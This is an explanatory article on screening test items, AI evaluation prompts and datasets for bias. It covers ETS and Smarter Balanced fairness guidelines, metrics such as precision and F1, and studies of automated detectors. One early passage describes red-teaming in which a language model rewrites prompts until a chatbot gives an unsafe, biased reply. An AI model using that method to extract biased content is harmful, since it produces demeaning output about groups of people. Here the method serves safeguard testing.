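# Screening prompts and datasets for bias before release, with automated detectors and human reviewers

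## What is screened, and what bias means in each case

Screening for bias means checking material before release for content that would disadvantage, demean or leave out some groups of people, and deciding whether to keep, change or drop it. Makers of educational and employment tests have done this for decades. ETS, the American organisation behind the GRE admissions test, began voluntary reviews in the 1960s and made them mandatory in 1980 (ETS, 2022). Developers of AI systems now do similar work on the prompts they use to test their systems and the data those systems learn from.

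Detectors, which are automated methods that flag possible bias, can do part of the checking. They range from lists of banned words to large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Trained people can also check the material against written guidelines, a process test makers call fairness review or sensitivity review. A flag from either source means only that a text may be biased, so someone still has to decide whether to accept it, edit it, relabel it, rebalance the set around it, or remove it.

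### The material

Test makers call a test question, together with its answer options and scoring key, an item. One example in the ETS guidelines is a question about the number of metres in 1.8 kilometres. The construct is what the test maker wants to measure, in this case skill at multiplication, and most judgements about bias in testing depend on it.

A prompt is the text that a test taker or an AI system has to respond to. To test a chatbot for bias, a researcher might ask it to write a job reference for a nurse named Mary, make the same request for a nurse named Mark, and compare the two references. *GenFair* (2025) describes how to produce such prompts in bulk, either at random, from templates with a slot for sex, race or age, or from grammar rules that vary the sentence structure.

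Some researchers write prompts to provoke a bad answer. For *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (2026), a language model rewrote each prompt that had drawn a harmless reply, making it more direct or having it ask for causes, typical traits or differences between groups. Each prompt had at most five attempts, including the original wording. The researchers kept the 262 prompts that drew an unsafe reply and discarded the rest. Such a set is good for stress-testing a safeguard, but it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users get a biased reply, because it leaves out every prompt that drew no unsafe reply in five attempts.

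A bias flag means something different for an evaluation prompt, because the prompt may be biased on purpose. "Why are older workers so bad with computers?" would be a fault in a school exam, but someone testing a chatbot may ask it to see whether the chatbot accepts the premise. A screener therefore has to know what each prompt is for before judging it. Much of the existing research treats each category of bias separately, with benchmarks for stereotypes about gender or race. *Bias Ahead* (2026) tries a more general idea, that some prompts are sensitive whichever group they concern, and that software could identify them as an early warning.

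A dataset is a collection of examples that developers use to train or test a system. For instance, they might train a forum's moderation filter on ten thousand online comments, each labeled "hateful" or "not hateful". Screening includes checking the collection as a whole as well as reading each comment, because some faults can't be found in any single comment.

### What counts as bias

In *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem* (2025), Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems from four leading publication venues and found that 155 gave no working definition of "bias". Without a definition, it is hard to know what a detector has found or what a reviewer should do about it. The word is used for at least four different faults.

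A construct-irrelevant barrier is something in a test item that makes it harder for some people for reasons unrelated to the construct, which is the skill or knowledge the item is meant to measure. For example, a pupil who multiplies well but never learned that a kilometre is 1,000 metres will get a multiplication question wrong if it depends on that conversion. The barrier here is required knowledge, but barriers can also be physical, as when a pie chart shows its data only in colour, or emotional, as when a passage upsets some readers so much that they lose concentration. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025), in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, add social, cultural and linguistic sources. They attribute these barriers less to the person alone than to an interaction between the person and the test that the designers failed to foresee. ETS distinguishes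 unfair questions from those that are only poor measures. If every group knows the metric system equally badly, the question measures multiplication poorly but is still fair. It becomes unfair when one group knows the system less well than the others.

Demeaning or stereotyped content is a fault even when it changes nobody's score. AI researchers distinguish allocative harm, in which people lose opportunities or resources because of who they are, from representational harm, which lies in how a text depicts them. Ghosh and Wilson use a list of five forms of representational harm from earlier work: stereotyping, disparagement, dehumanisation, erasure and unequal quality of service. Erasure is the absence of a group, so a reviewer cannot point to it in the text as they could to an insulting sentence.

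Screeners therefore find missing or under-represented groups by counting. If only 12 of the ten thousand forum comments concern disabled people, there is little data for training or testing the filter on that group, however good those 12 comments are. The research literature is also uneven. Of the 189 papers in the review by Ghosh and Wilson, 151 studied gender, 57 race or ethnicity, 39 age, 36 religion and 25 nationality. A screener who uses published methods will probably find more help with gender than with religion.

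Labels can also be skewed, which happens when the people or programs that assign them lean systematically one way. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared hate-speech ratings by nine language models with human ratings on ten survey questions about each comment. After the analysis adjusted for each model's overall strictness, 30 of the 90 pairings of model and question still showed a statistically significant departure from the human pattern. The models seemed to read the questions about severe content more literally than people did, yet they applied the overall label "hate speech" more broadly. Reversing the order of the questions could also make a model stricter or more lenient. Checking the comments alone would not reveal these skews, because two datasets with identical text can differ in bias if different raters labelled them.

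A single item can have several faults. *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (2026) lists risks in AI-written questions, including examples tied to one culture or region, gender stereotypes, and language complex enough to put non-native speakers at a disadvantage.

An item can also pass one check and fail another. The metric question doesn't name or insult anyone, so a word list would let it through, as would a reviewer looking only for offence. If the construct is multiplication and some of the test takers grew up with miles, the question fails a check for barriers. If the construct is conversion within the metric system, the same words pass that check. A detector given only the text of the question cannot tell these two cases apart, so someone has to supply the construct.

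### Why a gap in average scores is not proof

A gap between groups' average scores does not prove that a test is biased, though many people think it does. ETS gives the example of a tape measure, which shows that adults are taller than children without being faulty. Similarly, students who majored in mathematics outscore English majors, on average, on the quantitative section of the GRE.

An unbiased test question can still produce a gap between groups. Suppose strong pupils get a question right 80% of the time and weak pupils 40%, whichever group they belong to. If three quarters of group A and one quarter of group B are strong pupils, group A averages 70% and group B 50%. The whole 20-point gap comes from the share of strong pupils in each group. That share may well reflect an injustice, such as worse schools, but rewriting the question would not fix it.

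An item can also be biased when both groups have the same average. Suppose half of group A is strong, and the group averages 60%. Three quarters of group B is strong, but a barrier in the question lowers everyone's chance of answering correctly in that group by ten percentage points, so group B also averages 60%. Test makers therefore look for differential item functioning (DIF), a difference between groups in the chance of answering correctly among people of equal ability. Measuring DIF requires answers from real test takers.

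When the University of California faced a request to stop using admissions test scores, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), a professional body, argued against treating score gaps between groups as bias. Its *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019) quotes the field's joint professional standards, under which group differences "should trigger heightened scrutiny for possible sources of test bias" but do not in themselves show that a test is unfair. NCME also attributes the gaps to unequal educational opportunity. It lists plausible contributors, such as teacher quality and course offerings, but gives no analysis that would exclude a contribution from the tests. A gap alone neither proves bias nor rules it out, and it needs investigation because part of it may come from schooling and part from the test items. ETS adds a practical rule for test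 design, which is to prefer the measure with the smaller gap when two are equally valid.

### Measuring how well a screen works

People who build or buy a detector want to know how much of the biased material it finds and how much unbiased material it wrongly flags. For example, a detector might flag 15 items in a set of 100 that contains 10 truly biased ones.

| | Truly biased | Acceptable | Total |
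|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 81 | 85 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of truly biased items that the detector flags: 6 of 10, or 60%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly biased: 6 of 15, or 40%.
- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the detector wrongly flags: 9 of 90, or 10%. Specificity is one minus this rate, so 90%.
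- The base rate is the share of all the items that are truly biased: 10 of 100, or 10%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / (0.40 + 0.60) = 0.48

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays near the lower of the two. A detector that flagged all 100 items would have perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.18. Accuracy, the share of items the detector sorts correctly, is a poor guide when biased items are rare. The detector in the example scores 87%, while one that never flagged anything would score 90%. But F1 weights precision and recall equally, which is a weakness when one kind of error is worse than the other. In a licensing exam, a missed item may do far more damage than a needless flag, which takes a reviewer a few minutes to check.

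Precision also depends heavily on the base rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If a detector with the same 60% recall and 10% false positive rate screens 1,000 items, of which 10 are biased, it finds 6 of the biased items but also flags 99 acceptable ones, so its precision is about 6%. On a set in which half the items are biased, its precision would be 86%. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a precision figure unless the developer also reports the base rate.

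Recall can be low in practice. In *Automated item evaluation* (2026), a model that predicted whether test developers would reject an item caught 75% of the items they had abandoned and 66% of those with statistical problems, but only 27% of those with problems of bias, sensitivity, fairness or accessibility. Most of these last items (91%) were English language arts questions. The model was scored against the developers' own past rejections, so the 27% strictly measures agreement with earlier decisions. Almost every recall figure for bias has this limitation, because somebody had to decide which items were "truly" biased.

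### The order of work, and what it misses

The makers first set the screening criteria by writing down the construct, the groups to consider and the faults to look for. Detectors then check the material, reviewers read what was flagged and often much more, and someone decides what to do with each piece. For tests, the makers then check those decisions against data from trials with real test takers. The makers also keep an audit record of what they screened, how they screened it, who did it and what the result was. They use what they learn in later steps to improve earlier ones. *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (2024) describes how the Duolingo English Test puts AI-written content through automated filters and two human reviews, one for fairness and bias and one for quality. The staff can then use the findings to improve the filters, the review guidelines and the prompts that generate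 the content.

Material that passes screening can still be unfair, because some unfairness arises only in use. Some definitions of fairness depend on the outcomes of using a test, but ETS points out that these definitions conflict with one another and that nobody can apply them until the test is in use. Rodriguez and Thurlow describe a reading test that schools use to choose pupils for remedial teaching. If it selected 80% to 90% of the students of colour and only 10% of the white students, they would not use it for that purpose, whatever its technical quality. On this view, a gap in results can be reason enough to reject a use of a test, even if every question passed screening and the gap does not prove that any of them is biased.

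A topic that was harmless when screened can suddenly become distressing after release, for example because of a pandemic or a terrorist attack. ETS notes that testing programmes often search their stored questions again for this reason.

The construct itself is harder to check, because reviewers normally accept the test maker's definition of it. Rodriguez and Thurlow argue that much of the American curriculum rests on middle-class, European-centred ideas of what people should know. They give the example of wild rice cultivation, which American Indian communities in Minnesota have practised for centuries. It involves science, mathematics, history and agriculture, and could provide the context for test questions in any of these subjects. A reviewer who compares each item with the test specification will not notice that such knowledge is missing from the specification.

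## Setting the criteria before screening starts

On its *Fairness* page, ETS promises tests that "are not offensive or controversial". A reviewer who took this literally would have to reject every question in a survey of attitudes to abortion. To make such an aim usable, someone has to write down which groups to consider, which content to look for, how strict to be and when to make an exception.

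ETS issued its first written rules in 1980 and has revised them about every five years. The 2022 edition appears to be the latest, since ETS's *Fairness Review Publications* page lists the guidelines without a date and shows no later edition. In it, ETS calls a test fair if the conclusions people draw from its scores are equally valid for the different groups who take it.

Test makers did not always regard fairness as their job. *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* (Anne Davidson, Center for Assessment, 2025) compares two editions of the field's joint professional standards. The 1999 edition reported little or no consensus on what fairness was and left most of it outside the developer's work. The 2014 edition treated fairness as a foundation of testing, alongside validity and reliability, and made developers responsible for it. Another revision is under way.

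### Which groups

ETS asks reviewers to pay special attention to groups that face discrimination, and lists twelve characteristics: age, appearance, citizenship status, disability, ethnicity, gender, national or regional origin, native language, race, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. Reviewers should also consider combinations of these characteristics, because Black women may experience a question differently from both Black men and White women.

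A useful comparison is Smarter Balanced, a consortium of US states and territories that tests schoolchildren in English and mathematics. Its *Bias and Sensitivity Guidelines* (2021) open with a list of only nine characteristics. The list omits age, appearance and citizenship status, although later entries cover labels for older people, body shape and immigration. Anyone who borrowed only the opening list would miss those topics. The consortium has since updated the document. One version of its technical report cites a 2022 edition, and *Chapter 3 Test Fairness*, from the 2025–26 report, also refers to the document as the *Fairness and Sensitivity Guidelines*.

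Some rules about groups set numerical targets. ETS wants people from under-represented racial and ethnic groups in about a third of the items that mention or show people, and people with disabilities in 10 to 15%. The first target matches those groups' share of the US population, but the second is well below the 26% of Americans who have a disability, and ETS gives no reason for the difference. Reviewers still have to use some judgment, because the people's status matters as well as their number. For example, an item about Albert Einstein does not balance one about an invented woman.

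### Which content

ETS describes three kinds of barrier (knowledge, emotion and physical access), and some are much easier to turn into rules than others.

Physical barriers are the easiest to screen for. ETS advises writers not to use the letter A as a variable in a mathematics problem, because people reading aloud often pronounce it "uh". It also advises against labeling some things 1 to 10 and others A to J in the same item, because braille uses the same symbols for both. Software could search for either fault without any information about the construct.

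Knowledge barriers depend on who is taking the test. ETS expects almost all adults to know "board" and "boat" but not "joist" and "sloop". What children can be expected to know changes with every school year, and both organisations tell reviewers to rely on teachers of the relevant grade.

Emotional barriers are the hardest to define. ETS lists more than 40 topics to avoid unless they are important for validity, from abduction to witchcraft, and warns that no such list can be complete. It reasons that test takers are anxious and short of time, so even a passage that treats both sides of a controversy fairly may upset someone who strongly opposes one of them. Smarter Balanced adds that pupils cannot talk about an upsetting passage during a test as they could in class. It lists only twelve topics to avoid, and a larger number to treat with care. Pandemics and euthanasia are on the ETS list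 of topics to avoid, but Smarter Balanced allows them with care. Smarter Balanced also bars human pregnancy, which is not on the ETS list.

Word lists handle hidden references poorly. ETS warns that 88 can stand for "Heil Hitler" and that 14 refers to a white supremacist slogan. A detector with those numbers on its list would also flag harmless uses, such as any sum that came to 88. ETS instead asks developers to look up names and numbers that seem odd or arbitrary in context, a judgment that a simple search cannot make.

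### How strictly, and with what exceptions

ETS calls its rules flexible guidelines and lists factors that should make a reviewer stricter or more lenient. Reviewers should be stricter when the test takers are young, when the result decides something important such as a diploma or a licence, and when ETS wrote the material and could easily change it. They should also be stricter with tests of skills than with tests of subject knowledge, because a reading test can use a passage about almost anything, but a test on the Vietnam War may need to describe deaths in the war.

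How directly and at what length a text treats an upsetting subject also matters. A question about the average speed of a car is acceptable even though some test takers have been in car accidents, but one about the average number of children killed in cars each year is acceptable only if the construct requires it. A passage may mention that a cat killed a bird, but should not describe the killing at length.

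Under the main exception, ETS accepts material that would otherwise break a guideline if it is important for valid measurement and no similarly important but more appropriate substitute is available. Both organisations also warn against excessive zeal, using nearly the same example of a reviewer who rejects a picture of a mother and child because it might upset an orphan.

### A passage about illness

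Suppose a reading test for twelve-year-olds contains a 400-word story about a girl whose younger brother has just learned he has type 1 diabetes. She is frightened, then helps him plan his meals and watches their mother give him insulin. The questions ask for the main idea and the meaning of a word in context.

The story probably breaks the ETS rules. "Acquiring a disability or serious disease" is on the list of topics to avoid, and the additional rules for school tests also cover serious illness. The exception does not apply, because reading comprehension is a skill that many other stories could test equally well. But ETS also wants its tests to include people with disabilities, visible or invisible, and a second reviewer could argue that the boy helps meet that target. The reviewers would have to decide whether the story is about falling ill or about a child who lives with an illness. They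 might solve the problem by starting the story a year after the diagnosis.

Smarter Balanced's guidelines list serious illness as a topic to treat with care. Writers may mention it if they avoid graphic suffering and get facts right, such as the difference between the two types of diabetes. A story about a sibling who takes insulin for type 1 diabetes can meet those conditions and still conflict with other entries. The entry on family problems warns against detailed descriptions of a sibling's serious illness. The entry on medicines tells writers to avoid treatments for serious illnesses and not to show drugs, even prescription ones, as a way to solve problems. Cutting the insulin would satisfy the medicines entry but make the account of type 1 diabetes misleading, because people with the disease need insulin to survive. The reviewer has to choose which entry to follow and decide what counts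 as "detailed".

A test for doctors could fairly include far more upsetting detail than a school reading test. ETS gives the example of a detailed description of symptoms, which would be wrong for the reading test but may be necessary in the medical one.

### Writing the codebook

A screening team writes such decisions down in a codebook so that different people, or a detector, can apply them the same way. The entry below is an invented example for the reading test above.

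| Part of the entry | Serious illness |
|---|---|
| Scope | Reading tests for ages 11 to 13. The construct is comprehension. |
| Flag | A person in the text has a serious physical or mental illness. |
| Accept | The person lives with the illness, and the text has no graphic suffering. |
| Edit | The diagnosis or the treatment takes up more than two sentences. |
| Remove | A child or close relative dies or suffers in detail. |
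| Exception | The curriculum requires the topic, and no milder text would do. |
| Do not flag | A character misses a football match because of a cold. |

The two-sentence limit is arbitrary and a team might choose another, but two reviewers can apply it and get the same answer, which is much harder with "avoid undue detail". The team can test a draft by having two people apply it separately to the same fifty items, then rewriting the entries on which they differ. Developers can also use the same entries in a detector's instructions, provided they include the construct.

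Reviewers often learn more from examples than from definitions. In an appendix, Smarter Balanced pairs faulty items with repaired versions. One faulty item asks for the probability of drawing an ace from a deck of cards, which is unacceptable because the pupil has to know how many aces and cards a deck contains. The repaired version begins "There are 4 aces in a deck of 52 playing cards" and is otherwise almost the same. The pair shows reviewers that items may mention playing cards. Without it, they could easily assume that the entry on gambling rules cards out.

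A codebook also needs a date, because the rules change after items are in use. Smarter Balanced reviews its existing tests for newly sensitive content, and in 2021–22 it removed or replaced material in eleven interim assessments. Sometimes an old item has to stay. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's long-running survey of what pupils know, repeats some questions from the 1970s to measure change over time. ETS generally accepts these even where they break current guidelines, because a new question could not measure that change.

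### The dispute over what counts as bias

Rules of this kind keep a good deal of history and ordinary life out of tests, and critics object to them from opposite directions.

Randall (2023), in *It Ain't Near 'Bout Fair*, argues that test makers write their guidelines out of fear of complaints and lost contracts, and criticises both ETS and Smarter Balanced by name. She objects to the ban on pregnancy as a topic, for example, because 86% of women in the United States aged 40 to 44 have given birth, yet pupils will never see a pregnant woman running a meeting. She objects more strongly to the limits on slavery and genocide, topics she would allow in many subjects. In a mathematics test, pupils could calculate how much wealth indigenous people lost when the government seized their land. She also questions what test makers regard as neutral. Smarter Balanced allows writers to mention sexual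 orientation only when it is relevant to the construct, but readers will assume that a character is straight unless told otherwise, and reviewers do not treat that assumption as a distraction.

Randall proposes replacing the present rules with criteria that reward certain kinds of content. Reviewers would ask, for instance, whether a task gives students a way to address a real injustice, presents accurate and comprehensive information, or disrupts a false stereotype about a minoritised group. If a task did none of the things on her list, they would look for ways to add one.

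Both organisations allow any topic that the subject requires, so the disagreement is mostly about tests where the topic is optional. If a mathematics test should measure only mathematics, a question about seized land may provoke emotions unrelated to what is being tested. Randall wants antiracism to be part of the whole design, which would make that content relevant. Reviewers cannot settle this by examining the question more closely, because the two sides disagree about what the test is for.

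The evidence on either side is thin. Randall makes a good point that test makers assume such topics traumatise pupils without having studied it. She calls for that research but wants test makers to favour justice-oriented content in the meantime, and she offers no trial results for items written to her criteria. Her main example is a 2019 Massachusetts exam that asked tenth-grade students to write a journal entry as an openly racist character from the novel *The Underground Railroad*. After complaints, the state dropped the question from scoring. The education commissioner defended the process, citing field tests and reviews by educators and a bias committee. Nine of the committee's fourteen members were African-American, Asian or Hispanic, and Randall concludes that a diverse panel is not enough without antiracist criteria and training. That may be right, but a conventional rule might also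 have excluded the question. In its 2022 guidelines, ETS tells writers not to ask test takers to play a slaveholder, among other distressing roles, unless the construct requires it.

ETS has moved some way towards active representation. Its *Sensitivity and accessibility* page describes fairness review as a way to promote awareness of what various groups have contributed to American history and culture. In the foreword to the 2022 guidelines, ETS acknowledges calls for an antiracist approach but says it is not yet clear how to put one into practice or judge whether the result is fair.

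From the other direction, the education historian Diane Ravitch argued in *The Language Police* (2003) that pressure groups on both the left and the right had pushed publishers and test makers into censoring legitimate content. The rules for school tests partly support her complaint. ETS reports that dinosaurs, labour unions and theme parks are troublesome topics for some of its state clients. Ravitch and Randall both think that fear of complaints has emptied tests of worthwhile material, although Ravitch counted campaigners for representation among the pressure groups.

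A third position is that tests should take no side. The board that governs NAEP adopted a policy in 2002 that its questions must be "secular, neutral, and non-ideological". Writers may ask pupils to explain a political argument but may not promote a single view of a controversial issue. The board checks for balance across all the questions in a subject. A company writing questions for NAEP probably could not adopt Randall's criteria in full. ETS justifies neutrality on measurement grounds, saying that people who disagree with a passage have to set their beliefs aside to answer, which may lower their scores.

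The dispute also extends to AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to be kept out of models. The order covers purchases of models and does not apply to school tests. However, a developer that sells to the government may have to explain why any representation targets it sets for its training data are compatible with the order.

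### Why one test's rules fit another badly

ETS wrote its guidelines for tests designed mainly for use in the United States. The target of one third for racial and ethnic groups would make little sense in Japan or Nigeria, and ETS (2016) has separate principles for tests made for a specific country. Rules can also conflict. For tests that people take in many countries, ETS advises that pictured professors should look older than their students and dress conservatively, to avoid confusion. Randall objects that such pictures reinforce stereotypes that illustrations ought to break.

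Clients within one country differ too. Some of the school authorities that ETS works for want "the student" instead of a name. Others encourage names such as Hiroshi and Jazmin to show diversity, and some prefer Ann and Bob. A detector built to enforce one of these policies would flag items that are acceptable under another.

A set of prompts for an AI system differs even more from a school test. A safety tester needs to ask about many of the topics on the ETS list, such as suicide, drug use and discrimination. ETS has separate guidelines for AI systems, with different questions: where the training data came from, whether they reflect the people the system is meant for, and whether the system relies on a stand-in such as a postcode, which can track race even if the data don't include race.

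## Automated screening of test questions

A detector for test questions reads the text of a question and either flags it or does not. Stowe, Longwill and colleagues, most of whom worked at ETS, compared four ways to build one in *Identifying Fairness Issues in Automatically Generated Testing Content* (2024): a topic filter, a fine-tuned classifier, a language model that follows written rules and examples, and a prompt that the language model rewrites after each error. The study was an early one and used OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023.

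The study used 601 short texts, such as announcements, conversations and customer emails, that GPT-4 had written for a standardised test of English proficiency. Experts in test content labelled 118 of them (19.6%) as unfair, 57 for a knowledge problem and 74 for an emotional one, with 13 counted in both groups. The researchers illustrate a knowledge problem with a question about going to "one of The Eras Tour shows", to which the right response is that the speaker loves Taylor Swift. Someone who has never heard of the tour could understand every word and still not see the connection. They illustrate an emotional problem with an exchange about a man in hospital with Covid-19.

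Reviewers had already rejected all 601 texts for various reasons, and ETS could publish them only because it would never use them in a test. The "fair" texts in the study therefore have some other fault. This means the dataset can't be used to measure how often a detector flags material that is good enough to use, which a test maker would want to know.

### Topic filters

A topic filter flags texts about subjects that the test maker wants to avoid. It is more flexible than a word list, because it can group a text about a hurricane with one about an earthquake even if they have few words in common. Stowe and colleagues built theirs with a program called BERTopic, in four steps:

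1. The program converts each training text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. It groups texts whose numbers are close together and lists the most characteristic words of each group that has at least five texts. Each such group is a topic.
3. A person reads the word lists and marks each topic as acceptable or restricted.
4. For a new text, the program finds the nearest topic and flags the text if that topic is restricted.

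The result depends entirely on a question's topic, which is a crude guide to fairness. A filter might well classify both ETS questions about cars as road traffic and treat them alike, although one is about average speed and the other is about child deaths.

The researchers also built a filter from the ETS fairness guidelines instead of the test texts. On a tuning set of 24 fair and 24 unfair texts, it caught one unfair text, while the filter built from test texts caught 11. The guidelines describe faults in the language test developers use, which probably doesn't resemble the language of a text such as a cruise advertisement.

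### Fine-tuned classifiers

A fine-tuned classifier learns from labelled examples. The developer starts with a fairly small language model, such as BERT or DeBERTa, that has already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text. A new final layer turns the model's output into an estimated probability that a text is unfair. The developer runs the labelled texts through the model in batches, and after each batch a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to bring its estimates closer to the labels. To use the finished classifier, the developer picks a threshold, usually 0.5, and flags every text that scores above it.

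A classifier trained on labelled examples doesn't need a written rule, which helps when experts find a fault easier to recognise than to define. But it can only learn from the faults in its examples. After setting aside texts for tuning and testing, Stowe and colleagues had about 440 left for training, of which about 55 were unfair. That is a very small sample for learning all the ways a text might put someone at a disadvantage.

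### Prompts with rules and examples

A large language model can screen test questions for fairness problems without further training. The developer writes instructions, adds the text and asks for a one-word answer. Stowe and colleagues had GPT-4 return "True" for a text with a fairness problem and "False" otherwise, and tried five sets of instructions.

The shortest prompt was a generic three-sentence request for text free of bias, toxicity, special skills and negative emotion. Neither it nor a longer generic version found any of the 24 unfair texts in the tuning set. The researchers then condensed the ETS guidelines into eight rules, which found six of the 24. A much fuller summary of the same guidelines found only one. They wrote their most successful prompt after studying which texts the experts had flagged. It ruled out topics such as golf, cruises, Fahrenheit temperatures and fake news,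 and found 14 of the unfair texts.

None of the five prompts told GPT-4 that the test measured English, which may have made knowledge problems harder to find.

Adding examples to the instructions helped the weakest prompt most. Each example was a text with a short explanation of why it was fair or unfair. Adding three fair and three unfair examples to the short generic prompt raised the number of unfair texts detected from 0 to 11 out of 24.

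A developer can also write a separate prompt for each rule. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice questions used to test AI systems, does this for 19 rules of good question writing. Each prompt contains the flaw's name, a definition and six examples. Checking one question takes 19 prompts, but the output shows which rule the question may have broken, which a single "True" would not. The rules cover faults such as vague wording and implausible wrong answers, not bias, but a test maker could divide a fairness codebook in the same way.

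### Prompts rewritten after each error

Stowe and colleagues automated the way people usually write prompts by hand, which is to look at a mistake, change the wording and try again. GPT-4 uses the current prompt to judge whether a labelled text is fair. If the answer is right, the program moves to the next text. If GPT-4 has missed an unfair text, the program instructs it to consider what might be unfair and to add or change a restriction. If it has flagged a fair text, the program instructs it to loosen or remove one. GPT-4 then uses the new prompt for the texts that follow. The process stops when all the answers are correct, when they no longer change, or after a set number of passes.

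By the end of one run, the short generic prompt included warnings against questions about personal finances, hobbies not everyone can take up, and situations that assume a certain stage of life, such as planning for retirement. GPT-4 tended to add a sentence after a missed text and hedge an existing one after a false alarm. A person can read such a prompt and delete anything that conflicts with the codebook, but can't do this with a classifier's weights.

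Too many corrections made the prompts unwieldy and contradictory, and their performance fell quickly. Stowe and colleagues recommend using six to 20 texts in total.

### Results on familiar and new item types

The researchers tested the detectors on two sets of texts. The first set was another 48 texts of the item types used in training, half of them unfair. The second was all 66 texts of two item types kept out of training, and 15 of those texts were unfair. In the table, the "tailored prompt" is the one based on the experts' flags, and the recall figures cover both sets together.

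| Detector | F1, familiar types | F1, new types | Recall, knowledge | Recall, emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic filter from test texts | 0.40 | 0.36 | 26% | 59% |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.58 | 0.24 | 8% | 75% |
| Tailored prompt | 0.62 | 0.47 | 47% | 50% |
| Tailored prompt with examples | 0.73 | 0.50 | 36% | 56% |
| Tailored prompt, rewritten | 0.51 | 0.42 | 47% | 41% |
| Tailored prompt, rewritten, with examples | 0.77 | 0.22 | 24% | 59% |

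The best detector on familiar item types had an F1 of 0.77 (0.79 in the paper's abstract). It found 17 of the 24 unfair texts and wrongly flagged three of the 24 others, so its precision was 85%. Unfair texts made up half of this set but only 19.6% of the full dataset. With the same error rates, precision would be about 58% at that lower share, and about 23% if only 5% of texts were unfair.

The same detector found only two of the 15 unfair texts among new item types. Rewriting the tailored prompt seems to have fitted it too closely to the tuning set, where its F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.77. On the familiar test set, its F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.51.

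In their introduction, Stowe and colleagues report a best F1 of 0.46 on new item types, from the short generic prompt after rewriting. Their full results list 0.42 for that prompt and 0.50 for the tailored prompt with examples. These figures are imprecise because there were only 15 unfair texts, so detecting one more or one fewer changes recall by almost seven percentage points. The generic prompt scored zero on the new types without rewriting or examples.

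The detectors were generally better at finding emotional problems than knowledge problems. The researchers write in the text that DeBERTa found 75% of the knowledge problems, but their table lists that figure under emotion and gives 8% for knowledge. The table is more plausible, since they later call knowledge problems especially difficult. Upsetting texts often contain words such as "disease" and "accident", whereas the name of a concert tour looks harmless unless one considers who might not recognise it.

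This difference may also explain part of the drop on new item types. Of the 15 unfair texts among the new types, 11 had a knowledge problem, compared with 46 of 103 among the familiar types. The new set was harder in content as well as format, and the study can't separate the two effects.

### Predicting which items test makers reject

A test maker with a large archive has far more than 55 examples to learn from. In *Automated item evaluation*, published in August 2026, Hotaka Maeda of Smarter Balanced and Yikai Lu of the University of Minnesota used 52,759 English and mathematics items from a large American school testing programme. The programme had permanently rejected 34% of them, for reasons ranging from wrong answer keys to poor statistics in trials. Maeda and Lu trained a detector to predict whether the programme had rejected an item.

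They combined two classifiers. One took the text of each item as input, and the other took a two-sentence critique of the item written by a language model, Qwen3-0.6B. A small final network merged their outputs into a single probability of rejection. The idea is that a language model can draw on general knowledge when it writes a critique, while a fine-tuned classifier is better at turning text into a number.

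The fused detector, which used both item text and critiques, reached an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.59 for item text alone and 0.55 for critiques alone. Qwen3-0.6B did no better than chance when Maeda and Lu simply asked it to accept or reject each item, but its critiques still improved the classifier, particularly in detecting mathematics items with content errors.

At a threshold of 0.5, the fused detector caught 64% of all rejected items and wrongly flagged 19% of acceptable ones. It caught only 27% of the items rejected over bias or accessibility. That is eight percentage points above the rate for acceptable items, which makes the detector almost useless as a screen for bias.

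### Moving the threshold

A test maker who worries about missed items can lower the classifier's threshold. Maeda and Lu also report results at 0.25. The table applies their rates to 1,000 items, of which 340 deserve rejection.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 64% | 90% |
| Specificity | 81% | 42% |
| Bad items flagged, of 340 | 218 | 306 |
| Good items flagged, of 660 | 125 | 383 |
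| Items without a flag | 657 | 311 |
| Bad items among those without a flag | 122 | 34 |

Lowering the threshold catches 88 more bad items and wrongly flags 258 more good ones, or about three false alarms for each extra catch. F1 falls slightly, from 0.64 to 0.60. The detector wrongly flags good items much more often in English than in mathematics. At a threshold of 0.25, specificity is 31% in English and 56% in mathematics, although sensitivity is about the same (88% and 91%). At that threshold, the detector would flag three quarters of all English items.

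Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on what happens to a flagged item. Maeda and Lu suggest it for items written by AI, because a test maker can discard a good item and easily generate another. For items written by people, they suggest 0.5 as an early warning that an item may need revision.

Discarding good items may also change the makeup of the test. The detector tended to give difficult items higher rejection probabilities, so a low threshold could leave too few hard questions. Stowe and colleagues similarly worry that fairness detectors that flag too much could make test content less diverse.

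Maeda and Lu report the 27% recall for bias and accessibility only at a threshold of 0.5. Recall would probably be higher at 0.25, but 58% of good items also get a flag at that threshold. Higher recall for biased items would mean little unless it were well above 58%.

### Why the detector missed most of the biased items

Maeda and Lu suggest that judging bias requires contextual and cultural knowledge that is hard to extract from an item's text. They may be right, but several other factors also limited their detector.

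The most important limitation is that Maeda and Lu left out reading and listening passages, which were too long, along with all pictures and tables. Most of the items in the bias group were English items, which often depend on a passage. A detector given only the questions from the earlier diabetes example, without the story, would have nothing to flag. Maeda and Lu put items in a separate category when the whole passage set was rejected, so missing passages may not explain most of the failures, but they could explain some.

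The model that wrote the critiques was also very small, with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the researchers expect a larger one to do better. Its instructions were to cover five kinds of problem, including cultural and demographic bias, in two sentences. Some of its critiques were poor. In one, the model criticised an item for lacking pictures, although the researchers had explained in the prompt that they had removed them.

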